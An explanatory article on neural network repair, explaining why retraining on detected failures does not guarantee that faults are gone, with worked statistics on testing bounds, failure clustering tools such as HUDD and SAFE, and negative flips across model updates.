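# Why retraining a neural network on its detected faults does not guarantee they are gone

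## What it means to fix a fault in a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but a training procedure sets the weights, which determine what the network does. When testers find inputs on which a trained network gives wrong or unsafe outputs, developers usually add those inputs, with the right answers, to the training data and train again. The wrong outputs tend to become rarer, but this does not show that the defect behind them is gone, which is much harder to establish.

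### Why there is no faulty line to correct

Training usually starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of examples. The resulting list of weights can be very long. SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network used as a test case in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), has 727,626 weights.

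A programmer who finds a wrong output in ordinary software can often trace it to one line and rewrite that line. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that ordinary programs express their logic through control flow, the order of steps and branches, while networks rely on weights and the functions between layers. A weight typically helps determine the outputs for many inputs. Fu and Li (2021) point out in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even a single weight can alter a network's output everywhere.

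Some researchers doubt that the word "fault" fits neural networks. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that humans introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, and its developers expect some of it. Sohn and colleagues still use the word for convenience. The doubt also matters in practice, because nobody expects a network to be right every time, so one wrong answer does not prove that it has a systematic problem.

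### Failure, fault and failure region

A small example shows what "fixing" a fault can usefully mean. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied networks with a restricted design that lets researchers convert them into readable Python code. In one task, the network received a list of one to seven values drawn from six symbols and had to state, for each position, how often the value there occurred in the list. One trained program answered its whole test set correctly, but when given a list of seven 4s, it answered "six" at every position. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its set of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had required a seven.

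The wrong answer on the list of seven 4s is a **failure**, meaning one wrong or unsafe output on one input. The program's inability to answer "seven" is the **fault**, the defect in what the network has learned, and it produces a whole class of related failures. The **failure region** is the set of all inputs on which that fault produces failures. Here it contains exactly six inputs, one for each symbol repeated seven times. The program must get all six wrong, but the test set had revealed none of these failures.

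Not all the faults in this toy setting were so easy to explain. Lee and colleagues ran another program of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists and found 42 failures. Six were the lists of seven identical values. In the other 36, some value occurred six times, and "six" was an available answer, so the missing label cannot explain them.

An ordinary image network has too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^1888 forms. Testers therefore infer faults from failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups misclassified images that share features and counts each group as one fault, which it calls an approximation. Because many failures can share a cause, a raw count of failures is, according to *CAFD* (2026), "highly misleading" as a measure of how many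 faults a test has found. *DeepGD* (2023) adds that failure-causing inputs tend to lie close together, as one would expect if failure regions are real.

### Retraining, step by step

A **repair** is any change to a network meant to remove a fault. Some methods compute new weights directly. **Retraining**, the usual remedy, is further training on data that include the detected failures, and it typically goes like this:

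1. Testers collect inputs on which the network fails.
2. Someone supplies the right answer for each.
3. Developers mix these examples into the original training data, often with extra copies or artificial variants. Sometimes they train on a small new set alone, which is one form of what engineers call fine-tuning.
4. They start either from fresh random weights or from the current ones.
5. Gradient descent runs for a fixed number of passes over the data, or until accuracy on held-back examples stops improving.
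6. Developers test the new network on the saved failures and on a general test set.

Retraining can remove every fault. For the counting task, Lee and colleagues drew 45% of the training examples from lists with large counts and retrained five networks from scratch, each with a different random seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices). They then tested all five networks on every one of the 335,922 lists, and every answer was correct.

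The same approach worked poorly on a sorting task. Extra examples with many repeated values fixed the five targeted lists on every seed, but the average number of failures across all 19,530 possible inputs rose from 11 to about 48. A later mixture of examples left 68, 1, 4, 0 and 2 failures on the five seeds. The one network with no failures came from about 30 exploratory retraining runs, and the researchers do not consider it a reliable repair.

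Results vary like this because chance enters retraining at several steps. The saved failures are a sample, and other testers would have found different ones. When training starts from scratch, the starting weights are random. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, in short training runs, two networks that differed only by a slight change to one starting weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions. The order of the examples also matters, because each batch changes the weights before the next is processed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also lists random alterations to training images, random operations inside the network, and low-level calculations that do not run identically twice.

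That last source is hard to remove. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that even with every other random choice held fixed, weights diverged within 100 steps on graphics processors, although runs on ordinary processors gave identical predictions. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades quickly as training continues. Retraining from the current weights may therefore be less erratic than retraining from scratch. A network retrained from scratch may also differ drastically from the one its developers wanted to fix, which Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, give as a reason not to start over.

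### Why a low loss does not hold an answer in place

Randomness is only part of the trouble. Gradient descent lowers an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network, and ℓ for the loss on example i, whose input is xᵢ and whose right answer is yᵢ. The formula does not require any single term to be small. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes and its 10,000 training examples include 10 saved failures. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If that probability is only 5% for each of the 10, each has a loss of about 3. Together they add just 0.003 to the average, so the average could be very low while the network still gets all 10 wrong.

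Extra copies of the 10 inputs increase the training penalty for mistakes on them but don't rule those mistakes out. *Position* (2025), which argues for training under explicit constraints, objects to turning "a non-negotiable requirement into a fixed trade-off" in this way. It concedes that a network can meet a constraint on its training data and still violate it on new examples. Developers can check the 10 inputs after training. If the network passes, that version handles those inputs correctly, but the next round of training may change its outputs on them.

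Sohn and colleagues write that retraining, because of its "stochastic nature", may fail to correct the misbehaviour and may damage behaviour that was correct. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that it can make arbitrary changes and introduce new bugs. Fu and Li say that retraining is not guaranteed to correct the network's behaviour even on the inputs the developers supplied, and that correcting it on a new input can undo an earlier fix. *PRUNE* (2025) repeats the warning, and *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), a case study with a company's car images, says that retraining "does not always correct the desired defects".

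These works all present or try out alternatives to retraining, so their measurements deserve a closer look:

- On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, retraining by Sohn and colleagues corrected about 549 unseen test images on average and broke about 452. They call their own retraining method too simplistic, as it used only the few inputs that their repair tool also received.
- Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned an aircraft collision-avoidance network and saw errors on its own repair set rise from 3 to 181. In their image-recognition experiment, however, fine-tuning got every image in the repair set right, with up to 752 images, at a cost of 8 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

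*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods and found that those that retrain or otherwise adjust the whole model corrected the most errors. But only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5% of the errors without losing overall accuracy, and 10 of the 11 used whole-model methods. Retraining may well be the best general tool available, but it does not guarantee that a particular fault will be fixed.

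### Three ways a fault can "come back"

Engineers who say that a fault has come back may be describing quite different events.

**The same input fails again.** The network gets the list of seven 4s right after one round of retraining and wrong after the next. Developers can easily detect this by keeping the input and rerunning it on every version.

**Other inputs in the same failure region can still fail after retraining.** A network retrained on seven 4s can answer "seven", but it might learn to do so only for 4s and still answer "six" for seven 2s. Rerunning the saved failures would not reveal the remaining fault, because they don't include the inputs that still fail. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a line from a clear image of a handwritten digit to a foggy copy of it, where every point on the line is the same digit in a different amount of fog. Fine-tuning uses a finite sample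 of those points and guarantees nothing about the rest.

**A different fault produces the same symptom.** Lee and colleagues found an example in a task that ranks values by how often they occur. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right ranking is 4, 3, 1. The original program answered 4, 4, 1, and a program trained with more data and more tied counts answered 4, 1, 1. The second position was wrong both times, but a correct count of the 4s pushed the scores towards the wrong answer in the original program, and a correct count of the 3s did so in the later one. A tester who had recorded only "second position wrong" would have concluded that the old fault had survived. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs also started from different seeds, but it shows that a symptom may not be enough to identify its cause.

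### What a guarantee would say

Claiming that a fault is gone requires a statement precise enough to be true or false. A **specification** defines which outputs are allowed for every input in a given set. For example, a specification for an image classifier might require the score for "stop sign" to be at least as high as the score for any other class on every image in the set. An input in the set whose output violates the specification is a **counterexample**.

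A **verifier** is a program that either proves that the specification holds for all inputs in the set or finds a counterexample. In practice, it may also run out of time. For a harder counting task, Lee and colleagues' verifier took about 100 minutes to check lists of six values. After eight hours it had not finished checking lists of seven, so they tested all 279,936 of those lists instead. A **falsifier** only searches for counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that the specification holds.

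Guarantees about a network f come in two forms. Write A(x) for the set of outputs allowed on input x. A **deterministic guarantee** covers every member of a set X:

for all x in X, f(x) ∈ A(x)

A **probabilistic guarantee** concerns inputs drawn at random from a distribution D, which describes how often each input turns up:

with confidence 1 − δ, Pr[f(x) ∉ A(x)] ≤ ε when x is drawn from D

The number ε is an upper bound on how often the network fails. Testing can produce a false bound by chance, but if the procedure were repeated many times, at most a fraction δ of the bounds would be false. An accuracy score alone is neither kind of guarantee, because it estimates how often the network is right without a stated confidence.

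Neither form implies the other when X and D differ. Suppose a counting program's only fault is the missing "seven", and let X be all lists of up to six values. The program is right on every list in X, so a deterministic guarantee over X holds. But if 10% of the lists users submit consist of seven identical values, the program still fails 10% of the time. Now let D draw evenly from all 335,922 lists. The failure probability is 6 in 335,922, or about 1 in 56,000, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 holds. But if X is the six lists with seven identical values, the program fails on all of them.

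Each implies the other in special cases. If X contains everything that D can produce, a proof over X shows that the failure probability is zero. A bound on the failure probability rules out every failure in X only if ε is smaller than the probability of the rarest input in X. For the evenly drawn lists, ε must be less than 1 in 335,922, and for images it would have to be too small to achieve.

To certify that a particular fault is gone, the natural choice of X is its failure region, but a verifier can check that region only if someone has described it. In the counting program, anyone can write the region down, because the code is readable and the region has six members. Developers of an image network usually have only some saved failures and perhaps a rough grouping of them. *TopoMap* (2025) found that no earlier study of the nature of deep-learning faults had tried to characterise the input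 regions that trigger them.

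## Image-recognition networks: what a random sample of failures leaves out

If a fault caused none of the failures that testers saved, nothing in the new training data targets it. Simple arithmetic shows how often this happens when testers draw images at random, and how much testing the retrained network then needs. Experiments with in-car cameras and standard image collections show how much it can help to choose images by better methods.

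### How many faults a sample misses

Suppose several faults cause a network's failures, and one of them causes a share p of the total. A tester draws failures at random. Each draw misses that fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a few common faults cause 80% of a network's failures and 20 rare faults cause 1% each, a random sample of 100 failures has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of missing any particular rare fault. On average, it misses about 7 of the 20. With 300 failures, the chance drops to about 5% per fault, but the sample still misses about one on average. Testers would need about 600 failures for a 95% chance of seeing all 20.

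Failures also get harder to collect as the network improves. If it fails on 1% of images, testers need about 30,000 labelled images to find 300 failures. If retraining cuts the rate to 0.1%, they need about 300,000 to find another 300.

In practice nobody has a list of the faults and their shares. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gets round this. Testers sort their n failures by fault and count the faults that appear exactly once. If that count is N₁, then

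share of failures due to unseen faults ≈ N₁ / n

In the example, a sample of 100 failures contains on average 7.4 rare faults that appear exactly once, so the estimate is about 7.4%. The true share of the unseen faults averages 7.3%. The two are close because a fault with share p appears exactly once in a sample of n failures with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which for a rare fault is almost equal to its expected contribution to the unseen share, p(1 − p)^n.

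The estimate doesn't show what the unseen faults are, how many there are, or how dangerous they might be. It also depends on someone sorting the failures correctly by fault, which involves much guesswork for image networks. Finally, it assumes that failures are drawn at random. An opponent who searches for failures, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, may not encounter faults in proportion to their shares.

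A random sample can also represent only the source it is drawn from. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from driver monitoring. UnityEyes, a simulator that generates images of eyes, picks head angles evenly between 160 and 220 degrees. Very few of its images show a head turned all the way to one side, where one eye is barely visible. A network could score very well on a test set from this simulator and still be unsafe whenever a driver's head is turned that far.

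### How much testing a retrained network needs

After retraining, developers test again and hope to find no failures. Let ε be the probability that the new network fails on a randomly drawn image. It passes N independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

N · ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ε ≈ 3/N

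The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε, which is very close when ε is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/N, the chance of all N tests passing would have been less than 5%. This is a probabilistic guarantee of the form defined earlier, with δ = 0.05. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the N tests raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

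A network that meets this standard can still have the fault its developers wanted to remove. If the fault affects one image in 10 million, 3 million random tests will miss it about 74% of the time.

All N tests must be run on the retrained network. In the formula, ε is the failure rate of one fixed set of weights, and retraining produces a different set, which may give different answers on any image. Suppose a network passes 2.9 million tests and fails the next one, and its developers retrain it until it gets that image right. They cannot run another 100,000 tests and claim 3 million, because the first 2.9 million were run on the old weights. They can reuse the old images if they run them on the new weights, but they must exclude any that influenced the retraining, including the one that failed.

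Reusing one test set also weakens the bound. Suppose developers train 20 versions, test them all on the same N images, and release one that passes with no failures. Even if every version fails slightly more often than 3/N, each has almost a 5% chance of passing. If the versions fail on different images, the chance that at least one passes is about 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the developers finished all 20 versions before looking at any results, they could correct for this by claiming a bound of (3 + ln 20)/N, or about 6/N. The correction no longer works once the results of one test guide the next round of training, because training then fits the network to the test set. In the extreme case, a network could memorise all N answers and still fail on most other images. Using fresh images for each version prevents this, but developers who keep trying until a version passes must still allow for the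 number of attempts.

Software engineers knew about these limits long before modern neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not demonstrate the failure rates expected of flight-control software, around one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

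Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that after software has run for t hours without a failure, someone with no other evidence should give only about even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. A similar result holds for separate tests. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after N tests without a failure, the chance that the next N also pass is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is close to one half when N is large. Passing 3 million tests would therefore give about even odds of no failure in the next 3 million images, which a driver-monitoring camera that classifies one image per second gets through in about 830 hours of driving. Successive video frames are also too alike to count as independent tests, so the real position is worse.

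A low failure rate may be enough for many uses, and some repair methods build a probability bound into the repair. But random testing needs a very large number of samples to show whether retraining fixed a rare fault.

### Sorting failures by cause: HUDD and SAFE

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg and the University of Ottawa tried to learn more from the failures that testers already have. They worked with IEE, which makes sensing systems for cars. Four of the six networks they studied came from IEE's driver-monitoring projects and judged gaze direction, whether the eyes were open, head position, and the location of 27 points on the face. The other two recognised traffic signs and eyeglasses.

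Their first tool, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), works as follows:

1. For each failing test image, HUDD calculates how much each unit in the network contributed to the output, working backwards from the output layer. The resulting grid of scores is a heatmap.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merges the closest ones into clusters. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.
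3. Engineers can look at a few images from each cluster and try to name the cause.
4. Engineers collect a large pool of new images without labels. HUDD picks the ones whose heatmaps lie closest to those of the failing images.
5. People label only the images that HUDD has picked. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until every cluster is the same size, adds them all to the original training data, and continues training from the current weights.

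The number of new images for cluster i is

Uᵢ = 0.3 · |T| · (1 − a) · |Cᵢ| / |C|

where |T| is the size of the test set, a is the network's accuracy on it, |Cᵢ| is the number of failures in the cluster, and |C| is the number of failures in all clusters. The 0.3 is a setting that limits the cost of labelling. Since |T|·(1 − a) is simply the total number of failures, the formula reduces to 0.3·|Cᵢ|. A cluster of 100 failures gets 30 new images, and a fault with no failures in the test set gets none. The duplication in step 5 helps with faults that are rare in the test set, but it cannot do anything for a fault that the test set missed.

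Some of the clusters made sense. In the gaze network, Fahmy and colleagues found one group of images in which the pupil was barely visible and others in which the gaze fell close to the line between two answers. Another group showed eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no answer. Like the counting program that could not answer "seven", this network needed a new output, which extra training images alone would not have added.

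In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with descriptions of the images produced by VGG16, a network trained on a large general collection of photographs. Their tool, SAFE, therefore needs no access to the faulty network's internals. It treats each dense patch of similar failing images as a cluster and picks the new images closest to the well-populated parts of a cluster.

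SAFE treats isolated failures as noise and leaves most of them out of its clusters. In one example, using the head-position network, a patch had to contain at least nine images. But the Good–Turing estimate relies on the faults that testers have seen exactly once. Anyone who applied it to SAFE's clusters would get zero and might conclude that there was nothing left to find. Attaoui and colleagues also deliberately exclude new images whose cause of error did not appear in the test set. They reason that such images would not improve the score on the test set, which they assume represents the real world.

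Both studies compared their tool with random selection, which means labelling the same number of randomly chosen images from the pool and adding those to the training data instead. The table shows accuracy on the test set, with the approximate number of failures in brackets. For the retrained networks, the failure counts are calculated from the accuracy and the size of the test set.

| Network | Test images | Before | Random selection | HUDD | SAFE |
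|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 132,630 | 95.95% (5,371) | 95.80% (5,570) | 96.23% (5,000) | 96.74% (4,324) |
| Eyes open or closed | 4,232 | 88.03% (506) | 92.33% (325) | 94.41% (237) | 96.29% (157) |
| Head position | 2,825 | 44.07% (1,580) | 66.30% (952) | 68.13% (900) | 69.58% (859) |
| Points on the face | 2,825 | 44.99% (1,554) | 73.83% (739) | 75.23% (700) | 79.17% (588) |
| Traffic signs | 12,631 | 81.65% (2,317) | 92.73% (918) | 93.03% (880) | 93.47% (825) |
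| Eyeglasses | 5,276 | 84.12% (838) | 96.67% (176) | 97.04% (156) | 97.14% (151) |

SAFE had the best score on every network, but random selection achieved most of the improvement on four of the six. On traffic signs, random selection removed about 1,400 failures, and SAFE removed 93 more. The exceptions were the gaze network, which random selection made slightly worse, and the network that checks whether eyes are open, where SAFE left about half as many failures as random selection. Neither study included a network trained for longer on the old images alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the extra images.

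Fahmy and colleagues also tried a method closer to the usual remedy, in which they took a random set of new images, kept only those the network got wrong, and retrained it on copies of them. The gaze network's accuracy fell from 95.95% to 95.77%, which means about 240 more failures.

Even after retraining with SAFE, the better tool, the head-position network still failed on about 860 images, more than half the original number, and the gaze network failed on about 4,300. These are net figures, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish old failures that survived retraining from new ones.

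The comparison also favours HUDD and SAFE because both tools choose new images that resemble failures in the test set, and the researchers then scored the retrained networks on that same test set. Random selection did not use those failures. In addition, all 2,825 images in the head-position test set show the same simulated face. Even a perfect score on 2,825 fresh images would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 940, and that bound would apply only to pictures of that face. Five of the six networks used AlexNet, a design from 2012, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current image networks, but reusing the test set would be a problem with any design.

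Simulators do allow one useful check, because they record the settings behind each image. The researchers listed settings that they expected to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two answers, and counted how many matched at least one cluster. SAFE's clusters typically matched 92% of the listed settings for gaze, 64% for open or closed eyes, and 80% for head position. HUDD's matched 71%, 50% and 60%. The settings missed for open or closed eyes matter little, because they all concerned gaze direction, which has little to do with that task. For head position, though, both tools missed two extreme angles at which the eyes and the shape of the head are hard to see.

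In *SAFE*, a short paper on the released tool, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) repeat SAFE's percentages, but figures of 64% and 80% do not support their conclusion that the clusters "appear to capture all possible misprediction causes". The researchers also wrote the list of causes themselves, so a cause they had not thought of could not count as missed. The corresponding paper on the earlier tool, *HUDD* (2022), makes the more modest claim that targeted retraining lets engineers show that they "took measures to improve safety".

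### Why more failures can mean more of the same

Collecting more failures may not reveal the faults that a sample missed. Yuan, Wang and Su (2024) found in *See the Forest, not Trees* that the usual automated ways of collecting failures can produce large numbers of near-duplicates.

These methods start with an ordinary image and transform it, for example by rotating or brightening it. If the network's answer changes, the altered image is an error-triggering input. Earlier studies usually used fewer than ten transformations. Yuan and colleagues used image generators to create many more, such as turning a face or opening an animal's mouth, and prepared 1,988 transformations for each network they tested. They made sure every transformation could cause failures.

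They then varied the number of transformations available to the search from 10 to 1,000 and counted the failures it found in eight networks. As the number of transformations grew, the count stayed flat with some search methods and fell before levelling off with others. A tester with only a few transformations could therefore find as many failures as one with hundreds, and could not tell from the count that most of the network's weaknesses were still unexplored.

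When an altered image does not cause a failure, the search keeps it for further changes only if it raises a guiding score, such as the number of active units or the network's uncertainty. This helps the search reach a failure region. But even a tiny failure region contains countless slightly different images, so the search can keep reporting new failures without leaving it. Images that lead out of the region tend not to raise the score, so the search drops them. In tests on five of the networks, ordinary searches had still not found a failure for every transformation after 10,000 rounds. Searches guided by the two scores that were best at producing failures were particularly prone to getting stuck.

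Yuan and colleagues propose counting the properties that cause failures rather than the images that fail. If changing an image's brightness can make the network fail, brightness counts as one "erroneous property", however many failures it causes. Once a transformation has caused a failure, the search stops using it and tries one that has not. With this rule, the search found a failure for every transformation, in most cases averaging fewer than two attempts per transformation.

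That result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose transformations they knew could cause failures. On a new network, a tester would not know whether a transformation that had caused no failures was harmless or just needed more attempts. Several faults can also involve the same property. A network might mishandle bright snow and dark tunnels for unrelated reasons, but this method would record a single brightness error and stop searching.

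The near-duplicates also cause problems in retraining. Training that reduced the loss on any one transformation increased it on about half of the others. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the eight networks on all their collected failures, the average loss fell every time, but the loss for about 30% of the transformations rose considerably. Those transformations had produced few failures during testing, so they had little weight in the average.

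A higher loss did not always mean more failures, so the researchers also measured how often each transformation caused a failure when they applied it at random. For the most damaging transformation, the failure rate rose in seven of the eight networks after fine-tuning, and the average across all eight rose from 81.2% to 93.0%.

Their remedy is to average the loss separately for each transformation and then add the averages, so that a transformation with 10 failures counts as much as one with 1,000. With this change, the worst failure rate fell in all eight networks, to an average of 62.3%, and the networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images. This is a clear improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, but in a typical network the most damaging transformation still caused a failure more than half the time. The researchers also measured only transformations they had used in fine-tuning.

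### What newer work adds on choosing images

Research from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards choosing varied images and judging methods by more than the number of failures they find. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a way to test likely failures first, and also measures how many types of fault the chosen images reveal. Its method came third on that measure, behind two older ones.

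Many testers use the simplest selection method, which is to choose the images the network is least certain about. A common measure of uncertainty is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the network's top two answers. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) explain in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* that images with a small margin are good at revealing failures, but many lie close to the same boundary between two answers and resemble one another. Choosing for variety alone can instead pick images that the network already handles correctly.

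Their method combines the two. It uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text, to identify the concepts in each image, such as objects or surroundings. It then builds a set of images whose concepts are as varied as possible. The best results came from choosing between 5% and 20% of the images by margin and the rest for variety. On three networks and at every selection size, fine-tuning on these images improved accuracy more than any of six rival methods did. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection, the method's improvement score was 5.7 percentage points above the runner-up's. The researchers repeated every fine-tuning run five times because the results vary by chance, and the experiments took about 61 days.

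Even a varied pool of new images contains only what somebody has collected. If no image in the pool shows a driver in mirrored sunglasses, no selection method can choose one.

A larger comparison, *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 ways of choosing inputs on images, film reviews and Android apps, selecting between 50 and 200 inputs each time. For classification tasks, distance-based surprise adequacy was the best method at finding failures. It picks inputs whose activity inside the network looks unlike that of the training examples, and on average 105 of the 125 inputs it selected were failures. It was also the worst method for retraining, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.28 percentage points. The best method for retraining, which picks inputs that produce a wide range of activity inside the network,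 raised accuracy by 4.37 points. The rankings for retraining also changed considerably with the number of inputs selected.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, so it doesn't by itself show that failures make poor training material. Zhang and colleagues measured improvement only on the inputs that a method had *not* selected. Their LeNet-5 network failed on about 132 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits. DSA selected about 60 of those failures, so even a perfect retrained network could have gained only about 0.7 percentage points on the remaining images. Random selection picked about one failure, so the possible gain was about 1.3 points. The measured gains were 0.42 points for DSA and 0.96 for random selection. Subtracting these from the possible gains shows that both retrained networks were still wrong on between 0.3% and 0.4% of the remaining images, so the two methods did about equally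 well on this network.

The scoring cannot explain the loss of accuracy on Android apps. On apps from 2018 and 2019, nearly everything DSA selected was a failure, and retraining reduced accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Accuracy probably fell because a set made up almost entirely of failures was very unrepresentative of ordinary apps.

Zhang and colleagues also came close to testing whether retraining removes one fault at a time. They sorted failures into clusters, much as SAFE does, retrained a network on 85% of the failures in one cluster, and tested it on the other 15% and on the failures in all the other clusters. With handwritten digits, averaged over three clusters, accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on the held-back failures from the same cluster and by 21 points on the failures from other clusters. For a network that predicts steering angles from road images, the gains were 87 and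 19 points. They conclude that each cluster represents a separate fault and that retraining fixed the targeted fault.

The large difference between the clusters supports the worry about missed faults, since most failures outside the targeted cluster stayed wrong. But "fixed" is too strong a word. The original digit network got every image in these clusters wrong, so a gain of 67 points means that the retrained network still got about a third of the held-back failures wrong, even though it had just trained on the failures most similar to them. The experiment also used only images that the original network got wrong, so it did not test whether retraining had broken any answers that were previously right.

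## Model updates: how a later version undoes an earlier fix

To find out which answers an update broke, developers have to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the answers one by one, because an accuracy score doesn't show this.

### Counting what an update breaks

A **negative flip** is an input that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip goes the other way, from wrong to right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

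NFR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f_new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

N is the number of test inputs, and yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 10%. The new version corrects 50 of those errors but gets 30 other images wrong that the old version got right. It now gets 100 − 50 + 30 = 80 wrong, an error rate of 8%. Of those 80 errors, 30 are new, so the negative flip rate (the share of all test images that went from right to wrong) is 3%.

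An update that fixed 20 images and broke none would also give an error rate of 8%. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, make the same point about "forgetting", which researchers usually measure as a loss of accuracy on old data. That loss equals the share of inputs the update breaks minus the share it fixes, so it can be zero when an update breaks many inputs and fixes equally many.

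A third version might fix 30 of the 80 errors and break 20 other images, lowering the error rate again, to 7%. But if the second version had fixed 10 of those 20 images, a fifth of its fixes are now undone. Comparing the third version with the second shows these 10 as negative flips, but comparing it with the first does not, because the first and third versions both get them wrong.

### Why fixing one input can break another

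A later update can undo an earlier fix because all inputs share the same weights. For example, a network might multiply two input numbers by the weights 0.5 and 0.6, respectively, and add the results. Input A is (1, −1) and input B is (−1, 2), and both should score above zero. A scores −0.1, which is wrong, and B scores 0.7, which is right. Training on A raises the first weight and lowers the second. If they move to 0.8 and 0.3, A's score rises to 0.5, which is right, but B's falls to −0.2, which is wrong. Weights of 0.7 and 0.4 would get both right, but training on A alone can move past them because it ignores B's score.

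The general rule for a small training step of size η on input a is

change in the loss on b ≈ −η · (∇ℓₐ · ∇ℓ_b)

where ∇ℓₐ lists how fast the loss on a rises as each weight rises. If the product of the two lists is positive, the step helps both inputs. If it is negative, training on a makes b worse, which researchers call interference.

Interference is worst when training uses only new data, because the training then does nothing to preserve the old answers. Ghiani and colleagues updated malware detectors repeatedly, each time with three months of newer Android apps. When they trained on the new apps alone, each update missed, on average, 3.17% of the malware in one collection that the previous version had caught. Training on all the apps collected so far cut this to 1.16%. Two established methods for preventing forgetting did no better than training on the new apps alone.

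Some inputs are also easier to flip than others. An input's margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other answer. A slight change in the weights can push a margin of 0.1 below zero, while a margin of 5 can stay positive through a much larger change. But developers can't rely on small margins alone to find the inputs that will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether low confidence in the old version predicted flips in five language model updates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on a large set of multiple-choice questions, but between 0.44 and 0.64, close to chance, on the 164 coding problems in HumanEval.

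Some flips would happen even if developers changed only the random seed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, that had different starting weights but the same accuracy of 78.3%. The copies differed on 10.4% of the test images. The researchers estimated that replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of images and correct existing errors on as many.

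### How often updates break answers

Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. Both versions had an error rate of about 30%, and the negative flip rate was 6.44%. If the two networks' mistakes had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 21%, so they mostly failed on the same images. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate by 4.4 percentage points but still left a negative flip rate of 4.89%. Starting training from the old weights did not prevent negative flips either.

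Language classifiers show the same pattern. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BERT, a language network released in 2018, on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They averaged each result over five random seeds. On four of the tasks, changing only the seed turned between 2.3% and 4.2% of answers from right to wrong. On a task about duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but turned 2.82% of answers from right to wrong, about eight times the net gain.

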